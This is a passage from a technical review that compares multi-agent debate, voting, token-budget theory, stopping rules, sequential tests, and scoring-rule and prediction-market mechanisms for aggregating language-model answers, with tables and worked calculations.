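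Even so, discussion corrected more mistakes than it caused. Agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, whereas the martingale theorem predicts no net gain. Ten mixed teams improved from 84.6% on their first answers to 87.2% after one exchange. Debate can therefore improve on a vote among its own first answers and still have no advantage over a vote with the same budget, because extra independent samples also correct mistakes.

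Independent work had a clearer advantage over debate in a further test on free text. Agents wrote short biographies of computer scientists, and other models checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the article could confirm or refute, 55.6% were correct after debate, compared with 64.6% in the pooled set of nine independent biographies.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that had made debate look worse than it was. Five of the models wrote such long replies that the transcripts filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one group of comparisons, enlarging the window reduced debate's gap behind voting from 1.84 points to 0.06. The figures in the table include this correction, but earlier studies may have the same fault.

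### Reading other agents or rereading one's own answer

A debate gives each agent another chance to answer and shows it what the others wrote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these two effects in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a small model each answered, then revised twice before a vote on their final answers. In the debates, each agent read what its nine peers wrote. In one control, agents reread only their own answer, and in another they read replies to unrelated problems.

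The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects. Qwen answered 1,017 questions from GSM-Hard, and every other row of the table is based on 100 questions. Scores are percentages.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated replies | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
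| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Agents that reread only their own answers did better than debating agents in all six rows, though Llama's differences were not statistically significant. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents gained 35 points over a single answer by rereading their own answers and 33 points by debating. The limit of 350 tokens per turn may explain part of both gains, since each revision gave an agent more room to calculate.

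Debate failed in different ways for Ministral and Qwen agents. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53% of the questions, but the group chose it on only 20.7%. Qwen agents agreed too readily. On the MMLU subjects, an average of 90% of them backed the most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after rereading their own answers, yet the group was right less often after debate. Agreement reached by discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among agents that worked alone.

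The experiment does not include a plain vote on the ten first answers, so it doesn't directly test whether debate beats one. It does show that these small models gained no more from reading their peers' reasoning than from rereading their own, though the debates used two to three times as many tokens.

### Human judges and model judges

People may use arguments better than small models do. Carro and colleagues compared people and small models as judges of staged debates between two advocates. Their human experiments had 507 participants. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

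Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser argue for one statement did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results were mixed for model judges without an assigned prior belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite statistically significant. The human judges who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had far more room to improve than the models.

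The study's closest test of debate among peers used panels of three to seven judges, who read the advocates' arguments and then either voted independently or discussed the case. Among human judges, a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, neither voting nor discussion improved accuracy significantly, and adding judges didn't help.

When copies of one model discussed a case, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had started out more confident. In such panels, sharing how confident each model is will probably not be enough unless the models also learn to use that information, as Zhu and colleagues tried to teach them to do.

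### Deciding what happened

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested voting and debate on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. After the events were over, three models read the same search results and decided whether each event had happened. This task is closer to fact checking than to forecasting. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and a small OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and as GPT-4o in its tables.

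| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate with one exchange, then a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than the best model, and its lead over the plain vote was not statistically significant. Debate trailed the weighted vote by a much larger margin. Of the 1,170 questions that both procedures completed, the weighted vote was right and debate wrong on 117, and the reverse was true on 37.

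Every model became less accurate after reading the others' responses, and their average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 75.8%. The martingale theorem can explain why debate doesn't improve accuracy, but not why it would cause this drop. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken arguments that persuaded agents to abandon correct answers.

Keeping the agents apart also preserved a useful sign of which answers might be wrong. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and their answers to these were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

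### Conditions under which debate has helped

Debate is most likely to improve on a vote when the first answers are poor. Across 62 sets of questions, Zhu and colleagues found that plain debate helped more on harder sets. On GPQA, their hardest test, plain debate beat the vote by 0.4 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. To hold debates only on hard questions, a system must recognize them without knowing the answers. Some procedures attempt this by starting a debate only when an agent is uncertain.

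Differences between the agents can help too, though the evidence is uneven. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical agents. Debate clearly beat an equal-budget vote in one of 20 combinations of team type and task, so that result may be chance. The margin was 2.8 points on MMLU, with a team of five agents drawn from four models, the weakest used twice. In Carro and colleagues' panels, mixing the judges reversed the earlier pattern, making right minorities more persuasive than wrong ones.

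The evidence that giving agents roles improves debate is weaker. When Choi, Zhu and Li assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best debates on professional medicine scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote, a difference of five questions. In the larger experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, debates averaged 81.9% when agents had personas and 84.4% when they didn't.

Debate may also help when agents have different information. Carro and colleagues cite earlier staged debates that helped judges when the advocates could read a text that the judge could not see. On Kalshi questions about companies, debate scored 68% and the weighted vote 58%, and Kota suggests that the agents gained from combining different readings of rich evidence. That comparison used only 50 questions, and all the agents had the same documents. The peer debates described above also gave every agent the same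 question and evidence, so they do not measure how much debate would help if each agent knew a fact that the others did not.

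## How many agents, how many rounds, and when to stop

Voting and debate can reach similar accuracy with very different numbers of tokens. Debate needs more input tokens, which the model reads, and more output tokens, which it writes, but the input grows faster.

### What each method costs

Five agents make five calls in a vote and 15 in a debate with two rounds of revision. Suppose the question has q tokens, each reply has m tokens, and in every round each of N agents reads all N replies from the previous round, including its own. With R rounds of revision, the total input is:

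Input = Nq + RN(q + Nm)

The table uses a question of 100 tokens and replies of 300.

| Procedure | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, 5 agents | 5 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Debate, 5 agents, 1 round | 10 | 8,500 | 3,000 |
| Debate, 5 agents, 2 rounds | 15 | 16,500 | 4,500 |
| Debate, 10 agents, 2 rounds | 30 | 63,000 | 9,000 |

The two-round debate among five agents makes three times as many calls as the vote but uses 10.5 times as many tokens. Doubling the number of agents nearly quadruples the input, because twice as many agents each read twice as many replies. If agents reread the whole discussion instead of only the last round, the input for five agents rises from 16,500 to 24,000 tokens.

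Providers often charge less for input than for output. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the two-round debate costs 5.3 times as much as the vote.

The equal-budget comparison by Ferreira and colleagues therefore matched the number of replies but not the total tokens or running time. Both methods produced about the same number of output tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

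Another way to use tokens is to have one agent write a longer answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna told a single agent to try several approaches and check its work. On the hard MMLU subjects, the single agent beat the ten-agent debate for all three models. Ministral scored 70.0% with about 1,500 tokens per question, eight points more than in debates that used about 28,600. But on GSM-Hard, Qwen scored only 43.5% with one longer answer, 15 points less than in debate.

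### The token-budget theory

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study agents that must fit everything they read and write into a fixed number of tokens, W. Each agent reads the question (q tokens) and a message of m tokens from each of the other N − 1 agents, and c tokens go to fixed overhead. The number of tokens left for reasoning is:

g = W − q − (N − 1)m − c

An agent with too little room can't finish its solution, while room beyond a certain point adds little. The theory describes the accuracy of one agent, p, with an S-shaped curve:

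p = p_max × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

Here p_max is the agent's accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which it reaches half of that, and κ sets how steep the curve is. If a share w of an agent's wrong answers goes to the most common wrong answer, the margin between the right answer and that one is Δ = (1 + w)p − w. The predicted best group size is the N that gives the highest value of:

S(N) = Δ√n

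where n is the effective number of agents. Adding an agent raises n but leaves less room for reasoning, which lowers Δ.

For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the fitted values are p_max = 87.4%, g₀ = 256 and κ = 6.9. The error correlation is about 0.35 and w about 0.4. A question averages 128 tokens, a message 320 and the overhead 64. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the formulas give:

| Agents | Tokens left for reasoning | Accuracy of each agent | Effective number | S |
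|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 2.08 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | 2.18 | −0.24 |

Five agents are best. A sixth leaves each agent 208 tokens, less than a typical solution needs, so most agents fail to finish.

In a vote, agents read only the question. By the same accounting, debate can beat a vote only if reading other agents' messages raises p_max enough to make up for the tokens those messages take away from reasoning. With five agents and 2,000 tokens, a rise of 0.6 points would be enough. With 1,600 tokens, each agent has only 128 left for reasoning, and no rise would be enough. In practice, reading one other agent's answer raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2 to 4 points and lowered Qwen's by about the same amount.

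Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested five models of up to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, question set, budget and group size, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was widest at small budgets, and for Qwen on GSM8K it was below one point at budgets of 6,000 tokens or more. The group sizes predicted by the theory, using only measurements of agents working alone, were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best size.

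The theory applies only when reading and reasoning draw on the same budget. If reading takes nothing away from reasoning, the theory's optimum is the largest available group. The models tested needed only a few hundred tokens per solution, so the budgets at which debate fails would be larger for models that reason at length.

### Comparisons at equal computing cost

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favorable conclusion about interaction between agents. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and estimated the computing time each method used. The table shows each method's best result with up to about 20 times the computing time of one answer.

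| Method | Best setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 agent | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 answers each | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting was the best choice for budgets up to about three times the cost of one answer. Above that, the layered Mixture-of-Agents method was usually the most efficient, and it achieved most of its gain at about five times the cost of one answer.

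Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points over the vote may be due to chance. Measuring cost by computing time also favors debate, because a chip processes input tokens together but writes output tokens one at a time, so reading takes little time. Each agent also had its own context window, so reading did not reduce the room for reasoning the way it does in the token-budget theory.

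Adding agents was a better use of computing time than adding rounds. Debate accuracy rose with the number of agents, up to four, and was highest when each agent answered only twice. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which used a different procedure, found that having more than two debating agents gave similar accuracy but took much more computation. Choosing a better model mattered more than adding agents or rounds. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 53% in every setup, even those that used more computing time than a single answer from the 70B model.

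An earlier study compared seven methods, including debate, under the same limit of 20 calls or 10,000 input and output tokens. Self-consistency beat the others, according to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026). The results of equal-budget comparisons depend on whether the budget counts calls, tokens or computing time.

### Choosing which questions to debate

Debate might be worthwhile if a system could use it only where it helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested this with two small models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question. The vote used three samples, and the debate used two agents and a moderator. The last column counts a question as correct if at least one of the three methods got it right.

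| Test and model | One answer | Vote | Debate | Any method right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

On MuSiQue, debate beat the vote by an average of only 0.7 points. It used several times as many tokens because the vote used little of its token allowance. Llama's poor result in GSM8K debates may come from the 192-token limit on each agent's first answer.

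Choosing the best method for each question would have added about 14 points on MuSiQue over the best single method. Some of that gain is probably luck, since three attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer.

The researchers then used disagreement among the three votes, which takes little compute to check, to decide when to debate. The table shows how debate changed the results of Llama's votes on MuSiQue.

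| Votes | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate was fairly safe when all three votes differed, but at least two votes agreed on 31 of the 47 questions where debate helped. The paper describes these 31 (66%) as unanimous wrong votes, but its figures show that only 17 were unanimous. Debating only when all three votes differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

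Asking the model to criticize its own answer gave no better signal. Llama changed its answer in all 127 unanimous cases, perhaps because of the prompt's wording.

### Fixed limits and agreement thresholds

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, each reading the responses of two randomly chosen peers per round. Three rounds, counting the first answers as one, averaged 77.3% accuracy and used about 12,400 tokens per question, while 14 rounds averaged 76.9% and used about 57,400. Two rules that stopped the debate once the answers had settled used 13,800 and 18,600 tokens and were no more accurate than three fixed rounds.

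The newer GPT-5.6 Luna did at least as well with three rounds as with 14 on all three tests, but GPT-4.1 fell from 96.0% to 91.3% on GSM8K. In a trial on 50 GPQA Diamond questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the improvement came by the fourth round.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) describes a stopping rule other than majority or unanimity. The debate ends when the entropy of the votes, a measure of how widely they are spread, falls below a set value. With five agents, the entropy is 0.97 bits for a 3 to 2 split and 0.72 bits for a 4 to 1 split, so a threshold of 0.8 bits would stop the debate at 4 to 1 but not at 3 to 2.

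These rules detect agreement, but the agents may agree on a wrong answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *From Debate to Decision* that when three different models debated questions they initially disagreed on, 23.9% of those questions ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Their remedy is to average the agents' probabilities for each answer and keep every answer above a threshold, which they set using questions with known answers. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person decides. With the threshold meant to keep the right answer 95% of the time, this rule sent a person 81.9% of the cases where the agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Simpler probability thresholds caught about as many.

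A vote can safely stop as soon as the remaining answers can't change the winner. If the first three of five agents agree, for example, the last two can't overturn them. In *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026), this rule saved 28% to 30% of calls when the budget was 16. It works even if the agents' answers are correlated, because it only has to give the same result as the full vote, whether or not that result is correct. Rules that stop sooner can change the result. One example, listed in *BARS* (2026), is to stop after a set number of identical answers in a row.

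### Sequential tests

A sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, collects evidence until it strongly favors one of two possibilities. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) applies this idea to models' answers. For a yes/no question, the steps are:

1. Ask an agent for an answer.
2. Divide the probability of that answer if Yes is right by its probability if No is right.
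3. Add the logarithm of this ratio to a running total.
4. Stop with Yes if the total reaches the upper bound, ln((1 − β)/α), or with No if it reaches the lower bound, ln(β/(1 − α)). Otherwise, ask another agent.

Here α is the accepted chance of choosing Yes when No is right, and β is the accepted chance of the opposite mistake. If both are 5%, the bounds are 2.94 and −2.94.

Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time and Yes and No are equally likely at the start. A vote for Yes adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and a vote for No subtracts the same amount. The test stops when one answer leads by four votes, which gives 3.39, because a lead of three gives only 2.54. If the agents err independently, the test's answer is right 96.7% of the time, after an average of 9.3 votes.

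Now suppose that on half of the questions all agents share one answer, which is right 70% of the time, while on the other half they answer independently. Each agent is still 70% accurate, but the error correlation is 0.5. On the questions with a shared answer, the test always stops after four votes. The results change as follows:

| | Independent agents | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of votes | 9.3 | 6.7 |
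| Accuracy when the test stops | 96.7% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy after four identical votes | 96.7% | 75.3% |

The test stops sooner and is wrong five times as often, although its calculated confidence is still 96.7%. More identical votes would not help, because they are stronger evidence that the agents share an answer, and shared answers are right only 70% of the time. A test that allowed for the correlation would never reach its stopping bound if the votes were unanimous.

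*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses a sequential test to decide when to end a debate. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1, and the test compares how likely that score is in a useful consensus and in an unhelpful one. The result is added to a running total, and the debate ends when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. In one example with bounds of ±2.94, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing and leads to another round.

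Morandi simulated correlation between the scores of successive rounds. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the rate of false consensus rose from 1.5% to 6.5%, slightly above the 5% target. The simulation does not cover mistakes that the agents share from the start.

The real debates were among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 200 questions per test.

| Procedure | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calls |
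|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three agents | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five-round debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Debate with sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

The test nearly always stopped the debate after one round on GSM8K, but on MMLU 99.5% of debates ran to the limit of eight rounds, because the judge scored a wrong consensus about as high as a right one. This problem was visible when the test was fitted to 40 questions with known answers, so a developer could have rejected the test before paying for the longer debates. The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, and the three-agent vote was the cheapest procedure on both sets.

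## Scoring rules, wagers and market prices

Voting and debate do not reward an agent for stating its true confidence. Betting methods try to do so by basing each agent's reward on how accurate its forecast is.

### Why honest forecasts can pay best

Suppose an agent believes Yes has a 70% chance of being right, and its payment equals the probability it gave to the right answer. If it states 0.7 for Yes, it can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it states 1, it can expect 0.70, so this payment encourages exaggeration.

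Under a proper scoring rule, an agent earns the most on average by stating its true belief. One such rule pays 1 minus the Brier score, or squared error. If the agent believes p and states r, its expected payment is:

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. For an agent that believes 0.7, the payments are:

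| Stated probability of Yes | Payment if Yes is right | Payment if No is right | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The incentive is weak close to the true belief. Stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 costs only 0.01 on average, while stating 1 costs 0.09.

The logarithmic rule, which scores an agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, is also proper. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily, since an agent that gives the right answer a probability of 0 has an unlimited loss.

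### From a scoring rule to a market price

Paying five agents by a scoring rule produces five separate forecasts. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows how to get a single one. The market has one current forecast, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel when these payments are added up, so the sponsor pays only the difference in score between the last forecast and the opening one, however many agents trade.

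In the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), agents make these changes by buying shares from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. A share in Yes pays 1 if Yes is right and nothing otherwise. If the program has sold x shares in Yes and y shares in No, its cost function is:

C = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of Yes is the rate at which C rises as x rises:

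Price of Yes = e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

With b = 100, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 works as follows:

1. Before any sales, x and y are 0, the price is 0.5 and C is 100 ln 2.
2. The price reaches 0.9 when e^(x/100) is 9, which takes 100 ln 9, or 219.7, shares in Yes.
3. C is then 100 ln 10, so the buyer pays 100 ln 10 − 100 ln 2, or 160.9.
4. If Yes is right, the shares pay 219.7 and the profit is 58.8. If No is right, the buyer loses the whole 160.9.

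These are the payments of the logarithmic rule, since 100 ln(0.9/0.5) is 58.8 and 100 ln(0.1/0.5) is −160.9, so the market rewards honesty in the same way. A trader who believes 0.7 gains 8.2 on average by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7, but loses 7.1 on average by moving it to 0.9.

The parameter b controls how quickly the price responds to purchases. With b = 10, the same move would cost only 16.1. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) explains that the sponsor's loss is limited even if the traders know everything. For a yes/no question that opens at 0.5, the limit is b ln 2, or 69.3 when b is 100. A small b lowers this limit, but it also lets one mistaken trader move the price with little money.

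### Five traders and one price

In the earlier five-agent example, the true answer is Yes. Suppose each agent trades once, in alphabetical order, with ample money. If the agents ignore the current price, each one moves the price to its own probability. The table shows this case and the case where they learn from the price.

| Trader | Own probability of Yes | Price after trading, ignoring earlier prices | Profit when Yes is right | Price after trading, learning from earlier prices |
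|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 58.8 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | −40.5 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | −28.8 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.40 | −11.8 | 0.86 |

If traders ignore the current price, the market doesn't combine their opinions, because the final price is just the last trader's opinion. The price ends at 0.40 when E trades last, and would end at 0.90 if the order were reversed and A traded last.

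In the last column, each trader treats the price as a summary of the earlier traders' evidence and adds its own. For example, B multiplies the market's odds of 9 to 1 by its own 1.5 to 1 and gets 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. The final price, 0.86, equals the earlier result from multiplying all five agents' odds. If the agents are copies of one model and share most of their evidence, multiplying their odds counts the shared evidence several times and makes the price overconfident.

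Caution or a limited budget can also stop the last trader from setting the price alone. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, proved where the price settles for several kinds of cautious trader and reviewed earlier results for others. Applied to the five agents, with equal wealth and equal caution, the results are:

| Traders | Where the price settles | Five-agent example |
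|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk, with limited budgets | Median belief | 0.45 |
| Cautious, judging gains and losses relative to their wealth (logarithmic utility) | Arithmetic average | 0.56 |
| Cautious to the same degree whatever their wealth (exponential utility) | Geometric average | About 0.59 |

A market among such traders gives much the same answers as simpler methods. The median falls on the same side of 0.5 as a majority vote, and the other two results are the averages described earlier. A market can do better than these methods only if the traders learn from the price, or if those with better information stake more.

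Profit is a poor measure of how well a trader forecasts because it also depends on timing, stake size and appetite for risk. C and D hold the same belief, for example, but C loses 28.8 and D loses nothing, only because C traded first. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore measures forecasts with the Brier score.

Betting markets among people have a good record. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, which beat major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons during US presidential elections. Markets among language models have a much shorter record.

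### Wagers as weights

In a wagering mechanism, each agent acts only once, so trading order doesn't matter. It states a prediction and stakes an amount on it, and the stakes become the weights in the group average. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a family of such mechanisms for language models, called WALLA. Once the right answer is known, agent i receives:

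πᵢ = wᵢ(sᵢ − Bᵢ − c·wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the agent's wager and sᵢ is the score of its prediction under a proper scoring rule. Bᵢ is the leave-one-out baseline, a score calculated only from the other agents' predictions and wagers. The constant c penalizes large wagers.

Honest prediction is best under this formula because the agent's prediction affects the payout only through sᵢ, not through Bᵢ or the penalty. The scoring rule is proper, so the expected value of sᵢ is highest when the agent states its true belief. This holds whatever the other agents do and however badly the agent has chosen its wager.

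To find the best wager, let A be the agent's expected score advantage, the average amount by which it expects sᵢ to exceed Bᵢ. Its expected payout is then wA − cw², which is highest at:

w = A / (2c)

If A is zero or negative, the best wager is zero and the agent has no influence on the answer. In an older mechanism without the penalty, the best wager was either zero or the maximum, so it showed whether an agent expected to beat the others but not by how much.

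In the experiments, c is 0.5 and the score for a yes/no question is 1 minus the Brier score. In the five-agent example, the agent that states 0.90 expects to score 0.91 and expects the other four to average 0.72 if they wager equal amounts, so its best wager is 0.19. If the true chance of Yes were only 0.60, the agent would score 0.67 on average and the others 0.74, so it should have wagered nothing. The mechanism makes an honest report the most profitable one, but an overconfident agent that reports honestly will still wager too much.

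### Two baselines and a limited deficit

WALLA has two variants. WALLA I uses the weighted average of the other agents' scores as the baseline, while WALLA II uses the score of their weighted average prediction.

WALLA I allows arbitrage, meaning a profit whatever the outcome. If two agents with equal wagers predict 0.9 and 0.1, their scores average 0.59 whether the answer is Yes or No. A third agent with no information can predict 0.5 and score 0.75 either way, so it always makes a profit if its wager is small enough. WALLA II removes this profit by using the score of the average prediction as the baseline, and the average prediction here is also 0.5.

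WALLA II has the opposite flaw. Unlike in WALLA I, an agent can gain when a rival's prediction improves. Suppose an agent believes 0.5, while one rival states 1 with a wager of 1 and another states 0 with a wager of 2. The rivals' weighted average is 0.33. If the rival at 1 moves to 0.5, which the agent considers correct, their average falls to 0.17. The rivals' errors no longer offset each other, so the baseline gets worse and the agent expects a larger payout.

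Both variants can pay out more than they take in, so someone must cover the deficit. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, the deficit on one question is at most R²/(4c). This limit does not depend on the number of agents or the size of their wagers, and it is 0.5 with the settings used in the experiments. A larger c lowers the limit but also shrinks the wagers.

### How learned wagers performed

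Luo and colleagues tested four small models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and two with medical training, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set the model's wager from its internal state. The networks learned from payouts on questions with known answers.

The strongest comparison method was a central one, in which a single network takes all the models' internal states as input and sets their weights. Confidence weights were based on how far each model's probabilities were from uniform. In the PubMedQA tests, which ask yes/no questions about medical research, only one randomly chosen agent received the relevant abstract. The table shows accuracy in percent.

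| Test | Equal weights | Confidence weights | WALLA I | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 76.5 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.4 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| PubMedQA, four different models | 76.5 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe | 71.7 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

WALLA beat equal weights on every test and trailed the central method by 0.3 to 2.7 points. Unlike the central method, it lets each owner keep their model's internal state private. Compared with the best single model, WALLA scored 1.4 points higher on MedMCQA and about half a point lower on MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

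The fifth dataset, BayesX, contains artificial yes/no forecasting questions in which good evidence often moves the right probability closer to 50%. Only one copy of Gemma received the evidence. With four copies, the WALLA forecast was on average 8.7 percentage points from the right probability, versus 33.0 for equal weights. Weighting by confidence did worst, at 44.0 points, because it favored the uninformed copies, which were more certain. Learned wagers can thus identify the informed agent even when it is the least confident.

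With twelve copies on BayesX, WALLA's average error rose to 24.0 points, compared with 7.9 for the central method. Eleven uninformed agents that each wager a little can outweigh one that wagers a lot. The paper's conclusion that it matches central methods therefore overstates WALLA's performance on BayesX.

The trained wagers also differed from the theoretical optimum. On MMLU, all four models had negative average payouts, even though each could have avoided losses by wagering nothing. This is probably partly because each network learned to predict the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is never below zero. If a model is equally likely to have an advantage of 0.2 or −0.2, its best wager beforehand is 0, but the average of its best wagers in hindsight is 0.1.

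### Paying when nobody knows the answer

Calculating any of the payments described so far requires the right answer, which the person asking doesn't have. This is called the resolution problem. A market on a forecast can wait for the event, although, as Kota points out, it still needs a trusted way to turn what happened into an unambiguous result. A question about medicine or law may have no event that would settle it.

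One solution is to pay only during training. WALLA's networks learn from questions with known answers, and on a new question the wagers serve as weights without payment. This works if the new questions resemble the old ones. The ARC-Challenge result is encouraging because the networks had trained only on MMLU, but both sets contain similar multiple-choice questions.

A model can also judge which answer was right, but agents are then rewarded for predicting its ruling, which may differ from the truth. Kota's best panel was right about 83% of the time when it judged past events. Suppose a judge is that accurate whether the true answer is Yes or No. An agent that gives Yes a probability of 0.7 should expect a ruling of Yes with probability 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.63, and a proper scoring rule would reward it for stating 0.63 rather than 0.7. If the agents and the judge share a misconception,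 the rule will reward the agents for repeating it.

A market can also use a later agent's forecast in place of the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, set this out as follows:

1. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability.
3. The last k agents receive a flat fee.
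4. Every other agent receives the payment it would expect under the logarithmic rule if the last agent's forecast were the true probability.

The design relies on the last agent knowing more than the earlier ones. Without the gap of k agents, an agent could profit by misleading the one that will grade it. With enough independent information in between, one false report has little effect on the final forecast. If all the agents repeat the same forecast, none improves on the previous forecast, so none earns anything.

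Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, where no agent gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that the agents start from the same prior beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. Copies of one model violate the second assumption. In the five-agent market with b = 100, where yes is the right answer, A's move from 0.5 to 0.9 would earn about 28 if the final forecast were 0.86, but would lose 73 if it were 0.40. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call empirical tests the most important next step.

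*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the related concern that the last trader is extremely powerful because it determines everyone else's payment. The paper suggests changing the reference agent from time to time, but Srinivasan and colleagues had already noted that doing so removes the limit on the sponsor's loss.

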